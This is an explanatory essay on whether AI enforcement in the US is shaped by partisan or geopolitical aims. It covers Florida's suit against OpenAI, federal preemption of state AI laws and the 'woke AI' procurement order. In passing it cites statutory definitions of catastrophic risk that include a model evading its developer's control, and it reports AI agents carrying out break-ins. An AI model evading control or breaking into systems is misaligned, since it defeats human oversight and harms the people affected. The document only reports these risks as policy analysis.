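# Does AI safety enforcement become tied to partisan and geopolitical agendas?

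## What would it mean for AI enforcement to be tied to a political agenda?

In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, largely over harm to children and other vulnerable users. On September 28 he went back to court to ask that OpenAI stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). A suit about a consumer product now also covered the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

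Enforcement is the use of legal power against a particular company or product, such as an investigation, subpoena, lawsuit, fine, ban or security designation. Officials choose whom to pursue, when, and what to ask for. They may base those choices on the size of the risk or on how well the case serves some other cause, such as a party's quarrel with Silicon Valley or a country's rivalry with China. Most cases probably involve some of each, so how closely enforcement is tied to a political agenda is a matter of degree.

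### Making a rule and enforcing it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can write rules that bind everyone who engages in a practice or bring a case against a particular company, and the requirements for each are very different. According to the FTC (2025), when the commission writes a rule against unfair or deceptive conduct, it must define the forbidden practice "with specificity", have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", and offer interested parties a hearing with some right of cross-examination. To bring a case against one company, it needs only "reason to believe" that the company has broken or is breaking the law, and no hearing covers its decision to pursue that company rather than a rival.

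Politics can influence enforcement more easily than legislation, because legislators have to argue in public about whom a rule should cover, while enforcers mostly decide in private whom to pursue. The FTC, for example, does not normally reveal an investigation before it files a complaint.

### Who can act, and with what power

In a consumer case, the FTC usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order for documents, testimony or written answers that requires no lawsuit. The company can petition the commission to narrow or quash the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to compel it. The agency can also use orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to make companies report on their business, even for a study with no enforcement purpose. When it brings a case, it can argue it before an administrative judge, settle it through an order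 in which the company admits no wrongdoing, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Its power to fine is limited, and companies mainly face penalties for ordinary unfair or deceptive conduct when they violate an existing order or rule.

State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and voters elect them in 43 states. In its *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's office relied on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and on older grounds such as negligence and public nuisance. For the older claims, it asserted "wide discretion" to decide what the public interest requires. It disclaimed any federal claim, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). A state can therefore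 sue a frontier developer without federal help.

The Pentagon's power comes first from being a customer, since it can cancel a contract or decline to sign one. Under a federal procurement statute, it can also treat a supplier as a supply-chain risk, bar that supplier from contracts for national-security systems, and direct other contractors to exclude it. The department needs a written finding to do this, but not a judge's prior approval.

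The Commerce Department controls exports. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which American suppliers need a license to sell it listed goods and technology. It can also prohibit transactions in technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software. These rules explicitly use nationality as a criterion, so the fact that Commerce pursues Chinese companies and not American ones proves very little about its motive.

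Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses and make their findings public, and a witness who refuses to cooperate risks prosecution for contempt. But Congress cannot punish people itself, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without trial. The Supreme Court also said in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not expose people merely for the sake of exposure. Congress still has some room to target a named company. In 2024 it passed a law that named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and required it to sell the app or lose the American market, and a federal appeals court held that this was not punishment.

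The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine the largest online platforms and search engines up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

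### What the statutes mean by catastrophic risk

Testing whether enforcement follows risk requires a definition of risk. For example, SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

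The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The European term, "systemic risk", is much looser. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale from the most capable models.

These definitions mostly describe harm that has not happened yet, which makes enforcement harder. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. An attorney general with a consumer statute and a grieving family's testimony has a case, but one worried about engineered pathogens has much less to work with unless the company has misdescribed its own safety. Enforcement would therefore tilt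 somewhat toward consumer harms even if no official had a political motive.

### Frames

Entman argued in *Framing* (1993) that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent, in order to promote a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. In his cold war example, American news reports presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

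The effect can be large even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said the first program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they said instead that 400 people would die under that program, 22 percent chose it.

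A frame also influences people through what it leaves out. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which were to go to war soon or to impose sanctions and probably go to war later. The coverage hardly mentioned negotiation, so that option won few supporters and officials felt no pressure to consider it.

Three frames recur in government action against AI companies. In the dispute over "woke" AI, the problem is a chatbot with a left-wing slant, the culprit is the company that trained it, and the remedy is to investigate the company or deny it government business. In the frame of competition with China, the danger is that a rival state will take the lead or obtain American data and technology, and the usual remedies are bans and export controls. In the child-protection frame, which is the simplest, AI companies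 harm children and the remedy is to punish the companies. Uthmeier, for example, promised to "make them pay for hurting our kids" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman of endangering children*, 2026).

However, officials' language alone is weak evidence of why they brought a case. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Similarly, a press release full of talk about China or children does not show that either concern decided the case, because lawyers often choose a target before they choose how to describe the case.

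### From Kingdon's coupling to coupling in enforcement

Framing helps explain how an issue is defined, but it is less useful for explaining why officials act on the issue in one month and ignore it in another. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed this question in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his scheme as three separate streams: the problems competing for policymakers' attention, the ideas and solutions developed inside and outside government, and the political conditions of the moment. Now and then a "policy window" opens, often briefly. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has put time and money into a cause, then connects a favored solution to a problem already under discussion. Kingdon called this joining of the streams coupling.

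He built on an older and less flattering model, the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In their view, organizations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a line that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes from their 1972 article. Zahariadis infers from this that when a problem opens the window, people look for a solution to it, but when politics opens it, they tend to have the solution already and look for a problem that suits it.

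Kingdon used "coupling" as a neutral term. In his scheme, an issue reaches the agenda only when somebody couples the streams, so every good law depends on coupling too. Enforcement is different because the legislature has already named a wrong and attached a remedy. An official who then brings in a further cause adds something the legislature may never have considered. Coupling in enforcement means that an agenda other than the risk itself influences who is pursued, when, and for what remedy. Even then, the risk may be real and the case legally sound.

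The definition needs care because scholars have used Kingdon's terms rather loosely. DeLeo and colleagues cite a 2016 review of more than 300 articles that found analysts used his terms but not his definitions.

### Four tests

Motives are hard to observe, but four features of a case are usually on the public record.

One way to test whether enforcement is political is to look at which companies it targets. If risk drives enforcement, it should target the companies whose products do the most harm or, for catastrophic risk, those with the most capable models and the weakest safeguards. But a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more injured users than a small rival, and suing it will also win more headlines, so officials motivated by risk and officials motivated by publicity would both choose the same defendant.

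The second test is timing, which is rarely conclusive. Uthmeier filed his September motion two days after a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, faced tens of thousands of security incidents with their models. He also filed it five weeks before Floridians voted for an attorney general. An observer could attribute the timing to the report or to the election. Timing is more informative when no new evidence preceded the action, or when officials held old evidence until a convenient moment.

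A third test is whether the remedy fits the stated harm. A halt to new models would do little for a child who is already using the current one. It fits the motion's other evidence much better, which includes break-ins by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The June complaint sought relief over children's data, misleading safety claims and money, but did not expressly request a halt to new models. The mismatch therefore partly reflects the growth of the case. A mismatch is more suspicious when nothing in the record supports the remedy and a political ally has been asking for it.

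The last test is whether the enforcer treats comparable companies alike. Walker and Lotz reported in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) that OpenAI answered the Florida motion by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Defendants always say something like this, but the report behind the motion also concerned Anthropic, and the motion sought an order against OpenAI alone. The reason may be innocent, since small offices often sue one large defendant to establish a precedent, and a rival may be under an unannounced investigation. Even so, this is probably the most telling of the four tests, because it compares companies whose conduct was roughly the same to find what else differed.

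### Why a political motive is not enough

An official who brings a case that does badly on all four tests has not necessarily acted wrongly. No agency can pursue every violation, so someone has to set priorities. Voters elect attorneys general and members of Congress partly to do that, and an official who ignored widespread anger about chatbots and teenagers would be a poor representative.

Entman found a problem with this defense. If one framing of an issue wins 40 percent approval and another wins 60 percent, it is unclear which result an honest representative should follow, and politicians do much of the framing themselves. An attorney general who campaigns on a danger, then cites public concern about it as the reason for a lawsuit, is partly responding to concern he helped create. This weakens the appeal to public opinion but doesn't make it worthless, since parents would have worried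 about their children without a politician's prompting.

The law defines selective enforcement narrowly, as pursuing one party while sparing others in the same position for a reason the law forbids. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case about race, the Supreme Court required defendants to show both that prosecutors had spared similar people and that they had acted for a forbidden purpose. Retaliation for speech is one such purpose. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to punish or suppress views they dislike. Ambition and partisanship are generally not forbidden purposes, so much enforcement tied to a political agenda will be lawful, and a company that objects to it will usually have to take its complaint to voters or legislators.

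## When does AI regulation divide the parties?

Attorneys general, members of Congress and the heads of federal agencies mostly owe their jobs to a party, so they gain more from a case when the parties already disagree about the harm behind it. In the early years of AI policy, the parties mostly agreed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *Policy & Internet*, January 2026) tries to explain why, and what might end the agreement. It draws on a survey of state legislators and a study of AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. It proposes four "partisan triggers", choices that can turn a new issue into a party fight: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they pick, who argues for and against, and which established policy area the issue ends up in.

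### What legislators agreed on

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent, which they describe as typical. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96 percent supported careful management of AI. The parties disagreed much more about how formal the rules should be and about police and military use of AI.

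| Share of state legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| supported privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| preferred formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| saw more risk than benefit in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| saw more risk than benefit in autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| saw more risk than benefit in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
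| saw more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| saw more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only 8 percent of Republicans favored industry self-regulation, while 53 percent preferred less formal government oversight. But they were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building the government's own AI capacity and expertise, and they ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups.

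The evidence that the parties disagree is stronger than the evidence that they agree. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so a statistical test could detect only a large gap between the parties, and a finding of "no significant difference" could miss a moderate one. The legislators who answered the email are also probably more interested in AI policy than the 98 percent who ignored it.

### "Bias" and "transparency" in Idaho

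In 2019 Idaho became the first state to legislate on AI in pretrial risk assessment, where software estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's supporters first told a House committee that the software let racial bias into the courts, and the original text would have required proof that each tool was free of bias.

One Republican representative denied that the tools took race or nationality into account. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", arguing that algorithmic bias was a theoretical worry and that the existing cash bail system was the real source of unfairness. Greg Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then changed his argument. He replied that, whatever the tools did about race, there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor".

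The bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney offered to amend it, and the legislature dropped the requirement to prove that the tools were free of bias. It kept the public's right to inspect the documents behind each tool, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously.

According to Jacobson and colleagues, the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Those companies lose business when courts use software to release people who would otherwise have paid for bail. So a commercial agenda that both parties could accept helped produce the law. A unanimous vote shows that an issue is not partisan, but legislators may still be responding to something other than the size of a risk.

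### Colorado's two votes

By contrast, Colorado legislators voted along party lines on a 2021 bill on insurance pricing. Its supporters presented it as a measure against discrimination, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academic testified. Legislators argued about whether racial bias in insurance was a problem and whether AI had anything to do with it.

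A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. Racial bias came up again, but as one concern among several. Six academics supported the bill, and the only two witnesses against it came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company with little lobbying experience.

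These two votes fit poorly with part of the theory. The insurance law only required companies to test their own systems and report the results, a fairly light form of regulation, yet it split the parties completely. The facial-recognition law was much stricter, pausing purchases by police and public schools, but it split only the Republicans. If the choice of tool mattered most, the facial-recognition law should have divided the parties more than the insurance law did.

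Illinois fits the theory better. In 2019, legislators from both parties agreed to require employers to tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. One Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small bloc of his colleagues voted no, even though the amendment contained no enforcement provisions.

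A simpler explanation fits most of this about as well. Republicans accepted limits on the government's use of AI, in Idaho's courts and Colorado's police departments, but resisted limits on private business. The 2019 Illinois law is an exception, though it required very little of employers. The problem, the witnesses and the sector all changed together across the four case studies, so we can't tell which of them affected the votes.

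### Subsystem shopping

Political scientists use "policy subsystem" to mean the people who regularly work on one policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice, along with their usual view of its problems and their preferred solutions. A new issue like AI does not belong to any one area, so its promoters have some choice over which area handles it. Jacobson and colleagues call making this choice "subsystem shopping." Advocates frame the issue, select a policy tool and recruit allies to place the issue in the area where the politics favor them most. In venue shopping, an older idea, advocates instead choose the court, committee or agency that will make the decision.

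In Idaho, Chaney discussed technology and society in general and avoided the argument over crime. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union helped by bringing up a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. In Colorado, the facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it was never only about criminal justice.

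Enforcers can similarly choose how to frame a case. An attorney general worried about a powerful model can bring the case as a matter of consumer protection, child safety or national security, and each framing has its own allies and opponents. This choice is one way a case becomes tied to a partisan or geopolitical agenda.

The researchers expected the early agreement between the parties to fade once proposals became tougher, lobbying became better organized, and AI became linked to issues already identified with one party. They suspected that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted mild rules to prevent stronger ones, while Democrats accepted the same rules as a first step.

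They acknowledge that the study covers only a few years and a handful of states. They examined only bills that passed, so they could not observe partisanship killing a bill. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI then mostly meant software for scoring defendants, applicants and customers, and catastrophic risk was rarely discussed.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The fight over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is a harder test of the theory, though an imperfect one because the researchers finished revising their article in August 2025, after the fight had begun.

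In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected, then agreed to a weaker version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate. She abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

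The margin exaggerates the agreement. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he had lost. By November, Republicans were again circulating similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The decisive disagreement was among Republicans, some of whom wanted to free AI companies from state law while others distrusted those companies or wanted to protect their states' powers. A theory about when Republicans and Democrats divide does little to explain that disagreement.

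### What the December 2025 order exempted

After the second attempt in Congress also failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. He argued for restraining the states because fifty sets of rules would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, because some states were regulating beyond their borders, and because the country was in a race with adversaries. He also said state laws were forcing companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models, and gave Colorado's 2024 AI Act as an example.

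Trump did the reverse of what the study calls subsystem shopping. Idaho's sponsor had won by taking the issue of bias out of the argument. Trump brought it back and tied all state AI law to a dispute in which Republicans had already taken a side.

The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on a state's binding promise not to enforce such laws. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deception overrides state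 laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Trump's order exempts child safety only in section 8. In that section, he told two advisers to draft a recommended federal statute that would not preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. The sections on suing states, listing onerous laws and withholding money contain no such exemption, so the Justice Department could sue a state over a child-safety law without departing from the order.

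Many people understood the order's child-safety exemption to be broader than it was. KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, described child safety as one of the exceptions to federal preemption. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) went further, saying that both the order and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made clear that the new powers would not be used against child-safety rules. If Sacks gave that assurance, it was broader than the order the president signed. The law firm Mintz (2026) was more careful and wrote that the order "hinted at" an exemption.

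Trump's text does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Most state laws on frontier AI address those dangers by requiring companies to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. But under Trump's text, Commerce was to look for state laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment. This made transparency rules, which had been the safe, bipartisan option in Idaho, a possible ground for a federal lawsuit.

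### The Utah bill

Utah soon showed how this would work in a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked for Google, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, report safety incidents and not punish whistleblowers, with civil penalties for violations. PYMNTS noted that the bill was similar to New York's RAISE Act. It won unanimous support in committee.

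Fiefia had done almost everything the study would recommend. He relied on disclosure, avoided the issue of bias and emphasized protecting children. According to News From The States, he told the committee that he did not want to micromanage algorithms and wanted companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe" and how they would protect the public.

On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public. In it, the administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", but gave no legal argument. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that officials had also been calling or meeting Fiefia for weeks and had told him that no change would make the bill acceptable. The bill's Senate sponsor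 mentioned national-security concerns but did not explain them when KUER asked.

The memo had no legal force, but it seems to have worked. Utah's House speaker said his chamber would "for sure" go ahead with a separate bill on the safety of companion chatbots, but would keep studying the bill the White House opposed.

In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), a White House official said the administration had never told a state it could not enact child-safety protections. Critics saw this as hypocrisy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, accused Sacks of paying lip service to children while pushing aside any law that got in the industry's way. But the official's statement and the memo can both be true, because the chatbot bill went ahead and the bill that stalled also covered frontier developers' plans for public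 safety. The most likely explanation is that the White House objected to a state regulating frontier developers, and that including child protections was not enough to save the bill. This is a guess, because the memo is only one sentence long.

Republicans elsewhere took Fiefia's side. On March 3, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, citing the order's child-safety language, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The next day, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), stressed that the bill created no new agency and no private right to sue.

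The study's advice on framing worked with the Utah committee but didn't overcome the White House's opposition. Even if a sponsor frames a bill in a way that neither party objects to, a president can still tell his own party to drop it.

### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, the White House set out its requests to Congress in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which puts child protection first. The White House asked Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use. It also asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to too many lawsuits.

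The framework's exemption for state child-safety laws is narrower than the order's. In December the plan was to spare state AI laws relating to child safety, which would naturally include a law written for chatbots. In March the White House asked Congress to let states keep enforcing their "generally applicable" laws protecting children, and gave the ban on child sexual abuse material as its example. That ban applies whether or not anyone used AI to make the material, but a law about companion chatbots applies only to AI, so it might well fall outside the exemption.

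States would also keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House described as "inherently interstate", or punish a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model.

The White House's proposal mentions frontier models in only one bullet point, in a section otherwise about electricity bills, data centers, scams and small businesses. The White House wanted national-security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and to plan for any concerns with the developers' help. It did not propose requiring developers to test models, disclose dangers or report accidents, and it opposed creating any new federal body to make rules for AI.

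Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* argues that the framework looks designed to split the loose coalition of people worried about AI. The framework covered the issues that matter most to Republican voters, such as child safety and data centers. It left out algorithmic bias, which matters to Democrats, and biological risk and loss of control, which matter to AI safety groups. Blackburn had published her own draft two days earlier, with reporting requirements for frontier developers and proposals on artificial general intelligence, and this timing gives the argument some support. But an administration that wants light regulation would leave out frontier rules even if it had no wish to divide anyone, and many Democrats also worry about child safety and the effect of data centers on electricity bills.

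Whatever the motive, if Congress adopted the framework, a state could still sue under a consumer-protection law, as Florida did in June, but it could not pass a law like California's SB 53. A request to halt new models, like the one Florida added in September, would closely resemble regulating AI development. State officials worried about catastrophic risk would have to base their cases on protecting consumers or children, the only grounds left to them.

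### The case for one national standard

The best argument for preemption is that a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so one large state's rule can in practice govern the whole country, though people in the other states never voted for it. Foreign policy and national security are also federal responsibilities. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that investors and executives in the industry also argue that regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China.

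The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly right. California and New York started from different casualty thresholds, and a company operating in both states has to keep track of such differences. But the similarity between Utah's bill and New York's suggests that states have also been copying one another. The argument about start-ups is sensible for a law like Colorado's but does not apply to laws that cover only the largest developers.

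Supporters of state laws mainly reply that there is no national standard to defer to. Fiefia told NPR that Congress is so gridlocked that its members "not only will not act, they can't act". If Congress barred the states from regulating AI development and then passed nothing, nobody would regulate it. This objection is strong against the 2025 moratorium and the March framework, but much weaker against a bill that replaces state rules with federal ones of similar strength.

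There is also a legal objection from Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group. He has argued at each stage that only Congress can override state AI laws as the administration wants. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. No court had settled the question by the end of November. Colorado had rewritten its law in May, before any judge ruled on the challenges to it from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

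A federal threat can therefore change state law without a court victory. Colorado and Utah both had reasons to avoid a fight with Washington, so the administration got some of what it wanted from a preemption statute, although Congress had not passed one.

### A bipartisan bill

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and instead required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the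 dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and organized labor.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in all (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, licensed outside organizations would check whether the largest developers were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing or incident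 reporting.

The three federal texts treat the same risks very differently.

| | Executive order, December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | State laws exempt from the proposed statute, but not from lawsuits or funding cuts | States keep general laws; Congress adds duties for AI services | States keep protections for minors |
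| Fraud and other consumer harm | No exemption for state laws | States keep general laws | States keep consumer-protection law |
| Developers' disclosure of frontier risks | State rules open to challenge; agency to consider a national standard | State rules on AI development barred, with no federal duty instead | Federal duties replace state ones |
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by name; agencies study frontier models' security implications | Emergency powers and outside checks for catastrophic risk |

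Three of the bill's six sponsors are Republicans, although the study suggests that Republicans would oppose a policy tool as strict as emergency power over a company's product. Catastrophic risk from frontier models may suit a bipartisan bill because the problem looks new and neither party is identified with it, as was the case with transparency in Idaho. Six sponsors are not a majority, though, and a House floor vote would be much better evidence of bipartisan support.

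### Money and the midterms

The industry treated AI as an issue for both parties. Its main political network, Leading the Future, had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Gage lists its largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

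According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) had spent $72.3 million by November 6. Groups favoring regulation spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's network spent $27.9 million. The industry figure is well below what its leading donors gave, so the count probably misses some of what the money paid for. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing their tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties.

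Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans were losing nearly everywhere, so it is hard to give AI much of the credit. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people asked about one issue tend to agree that it mattered. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

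Those ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because each one puts a single question to them. Gage counts 41 local votes on data centers in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them. Republican states had already seen some of the strongest resistance to new data centers, so this was probably not just a Democratic wave. But people voting against a data center may be thinking of their electricity bill or the noise, and their votes are weak evidence of whether they want rules for frontier models. Jacobson and colleagues cite recent polling in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI governance more generally has been growing.

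The election did change the preemption debate in Congress, which had been about how much state law to remove. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that proposed what she called "floor preemption". Federal rules would set a minimum, and state laws that protect people more would stand. Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, and Trump, who had spent a year trying to remove such laws, would still have to sign the bill.

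## How has the dispute over "woke" AI shaped enforcement?

In December 2025, Trump accused the states of forcing "ideological bias" into AI models. He had already turned this complaint into purchasing policy. On July 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directing agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that meet two principles he called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

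Trump's order describes at least one solid example, an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. The model was evidently Google's Gemini, and Google had already apologized and paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024. Trump blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which he called "an existential threat to reliable AI".

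### What the order requires

The first principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

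Under that last exception, a company could apparently sell the government a model with a slant if it was open about the slant. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets government-wide purchasing policy, to let companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model.

If a company breaks the terms of its contract and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. Trump claimed no power over what companies sell to everyone else, and wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

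### From principles to contract clauses

OMB director Vought (2025) gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline and the same day Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Agencies had to ask anyone selling them an LLM for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They could also ask how the company trained the model, what its safety filters block, and how the model scored on tests of political bias.

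Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. His guidance bans no model, sets no passing score, and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies were also slow, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which told contracting officers how to apply the guidance, is dated May 8, about eight weeks after the deadline.

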